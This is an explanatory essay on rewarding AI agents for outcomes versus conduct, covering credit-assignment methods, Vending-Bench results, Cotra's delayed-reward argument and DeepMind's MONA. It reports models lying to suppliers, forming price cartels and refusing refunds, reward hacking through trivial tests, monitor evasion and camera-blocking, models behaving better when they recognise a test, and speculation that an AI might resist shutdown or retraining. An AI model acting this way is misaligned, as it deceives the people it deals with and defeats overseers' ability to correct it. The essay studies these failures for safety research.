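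The result is encouraging for endorsement without outcomes, but the same Gemini model did the scoring in both training and testing. Xu and colleagues argue that any bias would affect all the methods equally. That may not hold, because the method that learns fastest from Gemini's scores will also learn Gemini's biases fastest. However, a second judge from the Qwen family ranked the methods in the same order. None of the three paragraph scores measured whether the report was true, so a model could improve on all of them while giving worse advice.

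### Judges without an answer key

Process supervision is unusually easy to test in mathematics. If Lightman and colleagues' labellers had consistently approved a false rule of algebra, the reward model would have picked wrong solutions, and the researchers could have found this within seconds by checking the answer key. They could then have rewritten the labelling instructions and tried again. Every claim that step labels work in mathematics, including the claim that they work better than outcome labels, depends on checks like this.

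Good steps and good results also go together more closely in mathematics than in most advice. Uesato and colleagues expected supervising steps and supervising final answers to have different effects in other domains, because a wrong step usually spoils a calculation, while manipulating a user may raise the user's satisfaction score.

So the experiments can't show how reliable an overseer's endorsement would be on its own. In Kenya, physicians preferred the treatment plans written with AI Consult, but it remained unclear whether patients did better. An overseer who approves each step of a 30-year plan may be as reliable as Lightman and colleagues' labellers or much less reliable, and nobody will be able to tell which for most of those 30 years.

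## Agents on long tasks: rewarding the result or the conduct

An AI agent that researches a question online or runs a business may take hundreds of actions before there is a result to reward, and each action changes what it sees next. Developers often train such agents with GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for mathematics. It compares the reward for each attempt with the average for a group of attempts at the same task.

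Suppose two of eight runs succeed and get a reward of 1, and the other six get 0. The average reward is 0.25, so every action in a successful run scores +0.75 and every action in a failed run scores −0.25, whether or not it helped. The full formula in *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization* (Yang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is about 0.43 here. This changes the scores to +1.73 and −0.58, but every action in a run still gets the same score.

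Some of this unfairness averages out. If the agent opens the key document in both successful runs and in three of the failed ones, the total credit for that action is 2 × 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = +0.75. The total for a pointless search that appears in all eight runs is zero. But long runs soon diverge, and many actions occur in only one of the eight. If the agent finds the key document only in one failed run, training makes it less likely to open that document again, just as it makes a blunder more likely if that blunder occurred only in a successful run.

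More runs would help, but if a good opening search raises the chance of success from 20 to 30 percent, reliably detecting the difference takes about 290 runs with the search and 290 without it, by the same formula as for the Kenyan trial. Training also has to separate the effects of hundreds of actions in each run.

When all eight runs in a group fail, every reward equals the average and the agent learns nothing. In *TRCA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) sampled runs from a small model early in training on several long tasks. Of these runs, 96.5 percent failed, and 85.6 percent of the groups contained no success. But human annotators and a language model examined the failed runs and found useful information in 72.2 percent of the actions, such as a valid operation or some progress on the task.

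### Dividing the credit

Researchers have proposed many ways to recover that information, and the methods differ in how much they need to know about the final outcome. TRACE needs the most, because the developer must already have the right answer. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained agents on questions that take many searches to answer. After each action, a copy of the original model, which training leaves unchanged, estimates how likely the right answer is, given everything the agent has read so far. The action's credit is

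credit = log(gap before / gap after)

The gap measures how low a probability the unchanged copy still assigns to the right answer. It is the average of −log(probability) over the pieces of the answer, plus a small constant. Halving the gap always earns log 2, about 0.69, whether it falls from 4 to 2 or from 0.2 to 0.1.

Suppose an agent starts with a gap of 4, takes four actions and then gives a wrong answer. It is one of the six failures in the group of eight.

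| Action | Gap afterwards | Credit from the result alone | Credit from the change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches and gets a list of links | 4 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Opens the right article | 1 | −0.25 | +1.39 |
| Repeats the search | 1 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Opens a misleading page | 2 | −0.25 | −0.69 |

The credits in the last column add up to log(4/2), which depends only on the first and last gaps, so an agent can't earn more by padding its run with extra searches. Ng and colleagues' step rewards cancel out for the same reason.

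The first search gets no credit in this table, although the agent needed it to find the article. Tao and colleagues therefore averaged each action's credit with the credits of the next two, giving later ones less weight, which raises the first search's credit to about 0.45. The exact cancellation no longer holds after this averaging. They then added the averaged credit to the usual comparison between runs, so the final answer still counted.

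Training with TRACE raised the score of a model with 4 billion parameters from 7.2 to 35.6 percent on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult research questions over a fixed collection of documents. Training on final answers alone raised it to 30.0 percent. A larger model scored 42.6 percent with TRACE and 36.4 percent without it. These figures mostly come from single training runs, so small differences mean little. The smaller model's score with TRACE fell to 31.1 percent when Tao and colleagues gave the step credits too much weight, and to 28.9 percent when they spread credit back over too many actions, which is slightly worse than using no step credits.

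TRACE suits questions with a short, known answer, but nobody has such an answer for a business plan. Yang and colleagues' method, TASPO, needs only a way to check whether each run succeeded and at least one success in each group of runs. A language model reads the successful runs and writes guidance, such as what an agent must do before a certain action will work. It then picks the guidance that applies to each run, without being told how that run ended. The agent's own model calculates how likely each action was with and without the guidance. Actions that the guidance makes more likely get extra credit in a successful run and less blame in a failed one.

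TASPO limits these adjustments and makes them average out over the run. If the limit is 40 percent and a failed run scores −0.25, each action in it gets a score between −0.15 and −0.35. Even a brilliant action in a failed run is therefore penalized, though less than a foolish one.

TASPO beat GRPO by an average of 10.6 points across three small models and three kinds of task: household chores in a text-based simulation, online shopping, and answering questions by searching. Yang and colleagues also tried a related method that learns from step signals without using the results. On the household chores, one model succeeded 28.1 percent of the time with that method and 74.2 percent with GRPO. Training with the related method also reduced the model's accuracy on the questions from 31.7 percent to zero.

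Step signals can sometimes work without final results, though. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes SELF, a method that uses no final reward in training. After each action, the environment responds with something like a search result or an error message. A second copy of the model, which has seen the response, calculates how likely it would be to choose each action in hindsight. Training moves the agent towards the second copy's choices and also teaches it to predict the response.

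SELF beat GRPO, which did use final rewards, by 4.1 points on simulated customer service and 3.6 points on tasks involving several apps. The customer service test counted a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeded, so it is a weaker measure of how often a customer would get good service the first time. Learning to predict responses seems to have been important, since an earlier method that used only hindsight scored 6.4 points below SELF on customer service.

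The method can correct only mistakes whose consequences show up immediately. An agent that promises a refund it can't deliver may get a friendly reply at once and an angry one fifty actions later. The promise looks like a good move in hindsight if the friendly reply is the only evidence.

Zhang and colleagues' method, TRCA, can also give credit when every run has failed. Before training, a language model writes checklists for each type of task. An action earns credit if it finds relevant evidence or completes a required operation, and loses credit if it is invalid. Satisfying an item for the first time earns extra credit, which reduces the incentive to repeat actions. With one model, TRCA scored 6.0 to 12.6 percent higher than competing methods on the shopping task. However, the method requires knowing in advance what counts as progress.

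Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, had an agent assess its own progress before each action and turned each assessment into a reward of +0.1, 0 or −0.1. They ignored these rewards early in training, when the agent judged badly, then phased them in. They phased them out before the end because such rewards can change which policy is best. The trained agents did about 8 percent better on average than agents rewarded only for results.

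In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) also found that a single reward or pass-or-fail test becomes less informative as tasks get longer, and that researchers respond by adding signals for individual steps. They warn that the step signals used in training and in testing may be based on the same mistaken idea of progress, in which case the tests would not reveal the mistake.

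### What a closing balance hides

Dividing credit more precisely doesn't help if the result is a poor measure of what the developer wants. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* provides good examples of this problem. In it, an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year. The agent finds suppliers online, negotiates by email, sets prices, handles complaints and pays a $2 daily fee. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and reliable ones may go out of business. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

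Andon Labs, a company that studies AI-run businesses, scores the agent only on its bank balance at the end of the year, and tells it so in the instructions. The company uses this score to test models rather than to train them, but a developer might reward the same kind of outcome in training.

Early agents mostly failed through incompetence. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) found that even models that usually made a profit had runs in which they misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in "meltdown" loops. Real shops were harder. In Project Vend, which Anthropic and Andon Labs began in mid-2025, Claude ran a small office shop in San Francisco (IntuitionLabs). Futurism describes a similar experiment in a newspaper's offices, where one agent ran a kiosk and another acted as its chief executive. The business started with $1,000 and went broke after the agent ordered a PlayStation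 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Anyone reading the orders could have spotted the problem long before the money ran out.

Models now make substantial profits in the simulation. In mid-November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with an average balance of $16,484, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with $15,515, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Andon Labs gives a margin of about $1,070 either way for Astra's score, so the gap between the two models may be due to chance.

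The balances don't show how the models earned the money. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares several models' conduct, including in a version of the test where agents run competing vending machines at the same location.

| Model | Average balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
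| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six competitive games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about thirty times |

Dishonesty isn't necessary for a high balance, since Astra earned more than all the models that lied. But the models also differ in skill, so this comparison can't show whether a particular lie was profitable. Some evidently were. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda, and its supplier refused to lower the price to $1.00. Opus then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. If the machine sold 2,000 cans a year, saving 35 cents on each would add $700 to the balance.

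Models also get prices wrong by mistake, so Andon Labs needed a way to distinguish these errors from lies. It counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model, or if the model's reasoning showed that it had invented the number. In another run, Opus 5.5 gave a new supplier false figures for what its previous distributor had charged. Each was 78 to 80 percent of the real price, and the model's reasoning included the calculation.

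A developer checking conduct this way would probably need another AI to do most of the reading, since eight runs of the vending business contain 24,000 to 48,000 messages. Some misconduct also appears only when agents interact. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its rivals and soon undercut it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

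If a developer used the closing balance as the reward, GRPO would reinforce the lie about soda prices along with everything else in a profitable run. A method that divided credit more accurately might make this worse, because the lie lowered the agent's costs for the rest of the year and so would get more credit than routine restocking. TASPO might extract "quote a lower price from a competitor" from the successful runs as useful guidance.

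The overseer could subtract a penalty from the reward for each lie or unjustified refusal of a refund. This would add process supervision to the outcome reward, as Festor and colleagues did by penalizing dangerous doses in sepsis treatment. But the penalty would apply only to misconduct that the overseer catches, so an agent could avoid it by deceiving suppliers in ways that are harder to detect.

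Recognising a test may also change how a model behaves. 新智元 reports that Claude Fable 5.2, which came twelfth with $9,628, recognised the vending test and recalled details from the paper about it. It treated a supplier's closure as a possible trap and customers' complaints as possible test questions. It ordered in quantities too small for wholesale prices and paid about 40 percent more than other models for the same goods. Andon Labs attributed only part of its low score to this caution.

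A separate experiment suggests that such awareness can make conduct look better than it is. In peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the same model took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of runs of a task designed to tempt it. The rate fell to 7 percent when the prompt presented the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it tentative. But if the effect is general, an overseer who grades conduct in tests may learn little about conduct elsewhere.

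Real businesses are harder to mistake for a test, but their results come slowly. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AIs invent businesses and try to make a profit from real customers. In early December 2026, a business called Santa Picked Up had made four sales and lost $177, and another called Same Day Funeral Programs had made two sales and lost $503. With so few sales, it is too early to say whether either idea was bad.

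### Rewards computed as late as possible

An AI's lie to a supplier may raise profits at the end of the year but lose money later, when the supplier finds out. A developer who learns of this can go back and lower the AI's reward. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that developers would do this routinely. She imagined a company called Magma training a model called Alex. She expected Magma to wait as long as possible after each task to compute the reward, even if the typical task lasted only an hour.

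This need not slow training, because Magma could reward Alex immediately with its best guess and correct the reward as more information arrived. Cotra expected the company to make small corrections to all its evaluations, not only those involving serious misconduct, because it would want Alex to be good at long-range planning. These corrections would also make Alex more likely to pass most tests of safe behaviour.

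Suppose one of the two successes in the group of eight runs depended on a lie, and three months later the supplier discovers it and stops deliveries. Magma changes that run's reward from 1 to 0, which lowers the group average to 0.125. The score for actions in the dishonest run falls from +0.75 to −0.125, while the score for those in the honest success rises from +0.75 to +0.875.

Cotra worries about what a long series of such corrections would teach, even though this one looks entirely beneficial. If rewards depend on what Magma knows months later, Alex does best by acting with those months in mind. It might do more careful work, but it might also hide mistakes well enough that nobody finds them, or try to influence the people who will review its record. An AI that cares about distant results also has a reason to stop people from shutting it down or retraining it before it achieves them.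 One reader who discussed the argument with Cotra agreed that caring about results months away would be fairly close to what a major danger requires.

One objection is that late corrections may be too little help to be worth making. Three months later, Magma will have trained Alex further or replaced it, so the corrected run may contain actions that the current model would never take. Many other things will also have affected the result. However, Magma could use late results to train the reward model that makes the first guesses. It would then reward its next AI immediately for the predicted long-term results of its actions, without revisiting old runs.

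Recent research also seems to be moving away from what Cotra forecast. The papers that Chen and colleagues surveyed add earlier signals to make up for uninformative final rewards, rather than waiting longer. But this is only weak evidence against her forecast, because TRACE and TASPO keep the final result as part of the reward, and a developer using either method could still revise that result months later.

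Developers can also simulate long-term results instead of waiting for real ones. A simulated year of the vending business cost $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with Astra. Training on such simulations could reward an agent for planning a year ahead even if nobody ever corrected a real reward, though the agent might learn to plan that way only within the simulation.

A deeper objection is that computing a reward late doesn't necessarily produce an AI that pursues late results. Turtel and colleagues rewarded their forecasting model according to later events, but its forecasts couldn't affect those events, so training didn't reward it for trying to influence them. Alex's actions would affect later results, but it could still earn good rewards by learning a simple rule such as "don't lie to suppliers", without considering the coming months.

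This is probably the best reply to Cotra, but it offers limited reassurance. An AI that is honest by habit and one that is honest because lies tend to come out would get the same corrected rewards. They would behave differently when a lie was unlikely ever to be discovered, and in those cases Magma would have no information for correcting the reward. If Magma refused to revise rewards, it would remove the pressure to plan months ahead, but the lie that took three months to discover would keep its +0.75.

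## Training on an overseer's approval instead of later results

Magma could also leave later results out of the reward and score each of Alex's actions only by how useful an overseer expects it to be. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed a training method of this kind at Google DeepMind, called *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). The agent learns to pursue only the reward for its current action, and the overseer considers the action's likely later effects when setting that reward.

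The idea goes back to Paul Christiano's 2014 essay *Approval directed agents*, which describes a human called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. Before acting, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. If Arthur played chess, it would look for moves that Hugh would think are good, unlike a program whose goal is to win.

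The less able of the two therefore limits Arthur's decisions. Christiano gives several reasons why Hugh might want Arthur anyway. Arthur predicts the ratings, so Hugh rarely has to give them and can oversee many agents at once. The imagined Hugh can also think for longer than the real one has time to, and he can rate very small decisions, such as which line of play a chess program should examine next. A program that made billions of these decisions, each as well as Hugh could with hours to think, might play much better than Hugh.

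Christiano also expects this kind of agent to fail gracefully. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur will do mediocre work and Hugh will soon notice. An agent with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, would have a reason to hide the problem from Hugh.

Hugh still has to rate actions in a way that accounts for risk. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives across. Christiano suggests that Hugh mark down a risky crossing even when the bridge holds, much as courts judge a trustee's conduct. Hugh can also make the rating for a collapse match the harm. If that rating is −1,000, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000, or about −9, so Arthur finds another route.

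The essay lets Hugh use "the benefit of hindsight" in his ratings. MONA rules that out.

### Rewarding one action at a time

Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA differ in what the agent tries to maximise when it chooses an action:

Ordinary training: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

MONA: r₁ + A₁

Here r₁ is the immediate reward for the action, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards for later actions, and γ is the discount factor. A₁ is the overseer's approval, her estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The agent still receives r₂ when it takes its second action, but r₂ no longer affects what it learns about the first.

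An agent trained this way can still carry out long plans. If the overseer thinks that a good report starts with a search for earlier studies, the search earns approval even though the search alone produces no report. The next step earns approval for building on the search, and so on for hundreds of steps. In a post introducing *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah write that ordinary training finds whatever sequence of actions leads to high rewards, including sequences that no human understands. Under MONA, they say, foresight comes only from the overseer's reward, so the agent learns a step towards a distant goal only if the overseer expects the step to help.

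In ordinary training, step rewards of the kind Ng and colleagues designed cancel out over a whole run, but they can't under MONA because the agent never adds them up. The overseer's opinion of each step, including any mistakes she makes, therefore determines what the agent learns.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high return through a strategy its designers would reject. The strategy needs at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. Single-step reward hacking needs only one bad action that earns a high reward, such as a flattering answer.

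Suppose an agent writes tests for a computer program and then writes the program. The overseer can check whether the tests are correct, but not whether they are thorough. She then rewards the agent if the program passes them.

| | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the tests | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Reward for the program | 0.6 | 1 |
| Value of writing these tests, ordinary training | 1.5 | 1.9 |
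| Value of writing these tests, MONA | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Ordinary training teaches the agent to write trivial tests. MONA removes the incentive to prefer them, even though the overseer is no better at spotting them. The agent has an incentive to prefer thorough tests only if her approval favours them.

The MONA paper states the general point as a theorem about incentives, using a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward it is trained to maximize. In ordinary training, such paths run through every later situation and reward. Under MONA, they run only through the action's immediate result, its immediate reward and the overseer's approval. The agent therefore gains nothing by arranging its own future rewards, but it can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current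 action.

Two further proofs concern how capable such an agent could be. If approval matched the value function of the best possible policy, MONA would find an equally good policy. If approval matched the expected return if a human expert took over after the action, the agent would do at least as well as the expert. This second result amounts to one round of the policy iteration that produced the AI Clinician, and it means that MONA can improve on imitating people. Both proofs assume that the overseer's estimates are exactly right.

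### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three small environments. In each environment, they gave both agents the same rewards and changed only whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

The first task was to write tests and then a program. The agent, a language model called Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a simple programming problem. A second copy of the model scored whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem. The agent then wrote a program and earned a reward for the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a penalty for length. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

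With ordinary training, the measured reward climbed while the programs got worse on a separate set of good tests. When asked for a program that sorts a list, the agent wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent earned a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on the separate tests, and its sorting program did sort the list. It had also tried trivial tests during training, but nothing rewarded it for continuing to write them.

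In the second environment, the agent wrote a summary of a loan application and used only that summary to accept or reject the application. A monitor penalised any reference to the applicant's nationality. In the invented data, the right decision matched nationality every time and matched the applicant's cash flow 70 percent of the time, so an agent that ignored nationality earned less reward.

The agent with ordinary training learned to base its decisions on nationality without alerting the monitor. The researchers confirmed this by changing only the nationality on each application, which made the agent's decisions much less accurate. The MONA agent's decisions did not depend on nationality, and it did about as well as an agent can without using it. The monitor's penalty mattered less than one might expect, since the ordinary agent behaved similarly in a run where the researchers accidentally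 rewarded references to nationality instead of penalising them.

The third environment was a puzzle on a grid of 16 squares, with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 points per move. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, so a camera ended the run when it detected a box going in. But the agent could first block the camera's view with one box, then push both into the hole. If this took 15 extra moves, the agent would lose 0.15 points but gain 1 point for the second box.

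The researchers took approval from the value function of a policy that already solved the puzzle as intended. Heath (2026) calculated the final rates from the researchers' released data in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. The agent with ordinary training blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5 percent of runs, and it behaved as intended in 7.7 percent. The MONA agent never scored twice and behaved as intended in 99.9 percent. MONA also corrected an agent that had learned to block the camera every time.

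The researchers then varied the horizon, which is how many moves ahead the agent's training counted rewards. With longer horizons, the agent blocked the camera more often. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the puzzle reliably. Even with large errors, though, some horizon let it do well without blocking the camera. Very inaccurate approval led to more hacking than no approval.

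These experiments support the theorem well, but they give less evidence about whether MONA would work in practice. In the puzzle, the overseer's approval came from a policy that already had the right solution. In both language model tasks, only the first step depended on approval alone, and the last step still earned a reward for a result, such as a correct loan decision.

The researchers also chose environments where ordinary training would lead to hacking. They had built another environment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of colluding but always went back to bidding up to their limits, as they also did when trained with MONA. The researchers suspected a problem with the training setup and left this environment out of their main results.

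One reader of the post asked whether the overseer model might as well choose the actions itself. Shah replied that the MONA agents' true performance rose during training, even though the overseer was the same kind of model. This suggests that the agents learned to do better than the overseer would have. The loan task is better evidence for this than the coding task, because in the coding task the researchers had told the agent, but not the overseer, to perform badly.

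### Approval based on a simulated result

An overseer who finds it hard to predict whether a step will help might prefer to simulate the rest of the task. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on the loan task. A frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. The agent still learned one step at a time, as MONA requires.

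Reward hacking returned. The agent quickly learned to write summaries that didn't mention nationality but still led the frozen model to decide by it. Changing the nationality on an application once again changed the decision.

The frozen model couldn't learn to cooperate, and the agent wasn't trying to help its own later self. But the approval now included the reward for the loan decision, and that reward was higher when the decision followed nationality. In the theorem's diagram, the simulation adds a path from the summary, through the later decision, to a reward included in the approval. The proof no longer applies, even though the agent still ignores its own future rewards.

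A separate analysis suggests why the frozen model was so easy to exploit. Early in ordinary training on the same task, a frozen model that read the agent's summaries did nearly as well as the agent. At that stage, the agent was exploiting how any such model would read a summary. It learned only later to write summaries that it could interpret better than the frozen model.

Simulated results had the opposite effect in Liang and colleagues' shop experiment, where they made chatbots more honest. The fault in that experiment was that the customer could believe something false when she gave her rating. Its measure of the outcome was sound, since a television either had 8K resolution or didn't. The loan task's measure was faulty because it rewarded decisions that the designers considered unfair.

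| How the overseer sets the reward | False claim that a television has 8K | Loan summary that reveals nationality |
|---|---|---|
| By judging on the spot | Rewards the claim | Gives no extra reward for revealing it |
| By looking at a simulated result | Penalises the claim | Rewards revealing it |

Hindsight feedback therefore addresses single-step hacking, in which an answer seems better than it is, while MONA addresses multi-step hacking, in which early actions set up an undeserved reward later. Farquhar and colleagues argue that for future superhuman systems it will be safer to rely on foresight and find other ways to deal with single-step hacking. Liang and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about this, because immediate ratings did so much harm even with a small chatbot. The better choice depends on whether the developer trusts the overseer's predictions more than the measure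 of the outcome.

Some misconduct involves both faults. Claude Opus 5.5 lied to a supplier about soda prices in an email, and the savings would have come over the following months. Training with MONA would not reward the email for those savings, but an overseer who didn't know the real prices might still approve of the email as good negotiation.

Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of setting approval by how much they depend on results:

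1. The overseer imagines finishing the task herself and approves of actions that would help her. This is one of the safest options, but it restricts the agent to plans that she could complete.
2. She predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on. The researchers expect this to be the right choice in many cases.
3. She asks a better forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market.
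4. She finishes the task herself in a simulator and looks at the result.
5. She has the AI finish the task in a simulator.
6. She has the AI finish it in the real world, which amounts to ordinary training.

Under the third option, even a pure forecast can bring the problem back. Traders in a prediction market might notice that a loan summary reveals nationality, expect the summary to lead to a high reward, and raise its price. The overseer would then reward the summary without knowing why its price was high.

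The same reasoning rules out the automatic step labels from mathematics, because they depend on final answers. An overseer can still research an action for thousands of hours or ask the agent to explain it before making her forecast, but she can't check what the action led to. In the surgery example, she could not wait for the patient's pain score at six weeks before deciding whether to approve of the operation.

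In the discussion of the post by Farquhar and colleagues, Shah suggested relaxing this rule slightly for an agent that uses a computer. The overseer could see the immediate result of each action, such as the page that opens after a click, which would prevent many silly mistakes. Shah expected other mistakes would mostly waste time. For example, if the overseer approves of clicking a restaurant's menu when the agent should be booking a table, she can approve of going back at the next step.

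### Single steps, surprising strategies and the size of a step

MONA does nothing to prevent single-step reward hacking. In the coding task, some agents wrote programs that recognised each test and returned the expected answer from a list. A penalty for long programs happened to outweigh the reward for doing this. MONA would not have prevented the OpenAI update that made its model flatter users either, because users rate a flattering answer as soon as they read it.

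Farquhar and colleagues consider single-step hacking the easier problem. They argue that one action gives an agent fewer ways to interfere with its evaluation, is less likely to lead to a situation that no human has seen before, and can do less damage. These advantages depend on the size of a step, which the developer chooses. A step could be a click, a message or a hundred clicks. They recommend making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, and safely smaller than the agent would need to do unacceptable harm. They say this could be a severe constraint for AI systems far more capable than people, and nobody knows how short the steps would have to be.

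Advice with long-term consequences can come in a single answer, such as a recommendation to have an operation that will affect the patient for ten years, or a 30-year investment plan. If the overseer misjudges such an answer, training directly rewards the mistake, and MONA provides no more protection than ordinary foresight evaluation. MONA helps more when an adviser acts repeatedly and could use its early answers to influence how people judge the later ones.

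Training on approval also loses good strategies that people can't foresee. In a match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move, now known as move 37, that looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only after the game that it was brilliant. An overseer would not have approved of it beforehand, so an agent trained with MONA would have been unlikely to learn it.

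Go has a perfect measure of success, so a baffling move that wins the game is a good move. When the measure is flawed, a baffling strategy that scores well may be a real discovery, or it may exploit an error in the measure. The overseer often can't tell which, and MONA gives up both. This is close to refusing the inscrutable design in Christiano's particle accelerator example, except that the agent can explain its design before the overseer decides, so it can still get approval for ideas she would never have had. But Farquhar and colleagues warn that letting the agent explain makes single-step hacking more likely, since a persuasive explanation can earn approval for a bad idea.

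The researchers did not recommend MONA for the AI systems of early 2025. They preferred better monitoring because they thought reward hacking was still easy enough to notice and correct. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be intolerable and the monitor might miss some. Training an agent against a weak monitor can teach it to avoid detection, which they compared to breeding resistant bacteria with weak antibiotics.

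### Ngo's doubts about short-sighted training

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in 2020 that myopic training, which rewards an agent only for its next step, has no major benefit that would justify the burden it puts on the overseer. Suppose an agent sends an email. In ordinary training, the overseer can give it no reward at first, then reward the agent when a good reply arrives, and the algorithm will assign some of the credit to the email. In myopic training, she has to decide how good the email is without seeing the reply.

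The overseer could wait to see a whole sequence of actions before approving any of them, but Ngo pointed out that this brings back the danger. If the sequence ends by fooling her into thinking that everything went very well, she will approve each action that led there, and the agent will learn the same scheme that ordinary rewards would have taught it. Farquhar and colleagues later observed this kind of failure in their test with the frozen model.

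One reader replied with Christiano's point that somebody has to predict the long-term effects, and added that leaving this to the agent is more dangerous. A small error in an ordinary reward can lead to a high reward for a disastrous strategy. Under approval training, the overseer would have to endorse the steps that led to the disaster. If an agent rewarded for collecting berries tried to take over the world to get more, the overseer would disapprove and the agent would stop.

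Ngo replied that an overseer watching that closely could correct ordinary rewards too. He also argued that approval carries the same risk if the overseer approves of actions because she expects them to produce berries. Gaining money and influence helps with collecting berries, so an overseer who predicts accurately will approve of it.

Ngo and the reader agreed that their main disagreement was about whether an overseer can judge an action without estimating its consequences. The reader thought an overseer could, especially one more capable than the agent. Ngo doubted it, and asked how anyone would train a superhuman Go player without using the results of games. He thought that if the overseer has to estimate the consequences anyway, she would do better to observe them.

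That argument is strong for tasks like sending an email, where the reply may arrive within a day. It is weaker for advice about back surgery or cancer research. The late results won't arrive in time to train the model, so an overseer loses very little by agreeing to ignore them. But she also loses the early results, which may be the best evidence she will have for years.

Ngo also doubted whether short-sighted training produces a short-sighted agent. *Open Problems with Myopia* similarly argues that myopic training might produce "myopic cognition" but isn't enough to ensure it. The post also warns of several ways a short-sighted agent could still deceive its overseer, even though deception often means giving up reward now to get more later.

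Farquhar and colleagues accept that an agent might have goals that differ from its reward, and might choose a step that commits its future selves to pursuing them. MONA would not reward that step, but might not train the habit away. The agent could also stumble into a multi-step hack if every step happened to look good to the overseer. The researchers think this is much less dangerous than training that searches for such hacks, though they have no proof that MONA prevents such hacks.

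### Replacing the overseer with a trained model

Long tasks involve too many actions for an overseer to consider each one carefully, so developers would probably train a model to predict her approval. Heath tried this on the puzzle with the camera. Two simple models estimated the probability that the agent was behaving as intended and the probability that it was hacking. An action's approval was the first probability minus the second.

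In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera to score twice, but it solved the puzzle as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. With perfect approval, the original agent did so 99.9 percent of the time. Heath attributes the gap mainly to too little training, since the run had 1,536 steps and the original experiment had about a million. Most settings had only one run.

The absence of hacking is hard to interpret, because an agent that usually fails at the puzzle has few chances to cheat at it. Heath acknowledges that the approval may have been too weak to teach the agent anything. The two models also needed examples of intended and hacked behaviour to learn from. A program can label these in a small puzzle, but MONA is meant for situations where nobody can reliably recognise hacking. Heath's runs were also too short to show whether the same agent, given a million training steps, would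 learn to solve the puzzle properly or start blocking the camera.

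## Research plans judged before and after they are carried out

Some proposals an overseer might have to approve take a decade to prove right or wrong. Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. According to Insilico Medicine (2026), which is developing the drug, AI identified the protein it blocks and helped design the molecule. The software proposed the protein in about 2019. On September 9, 2026, the company announced the first dose in its phase 3 trial, the large kind that regulators usually want before approving a drug. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well, so it may be about 2030 before the 2019 proposal is proved right or wrong.

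An earlier trial has already provided some evidence. Patients who took 60 mg once a day could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air after 12 weeks. *AI Meets IPF* calls this the first promising result at that stage of testing for a drug whose target and design both came from AI. But lung capacity at 12 weeks is a surrogate for what happens to patients over years. Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, reports that the chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, wants to show that the drug beats the standard treatment and changes the course of the disease.

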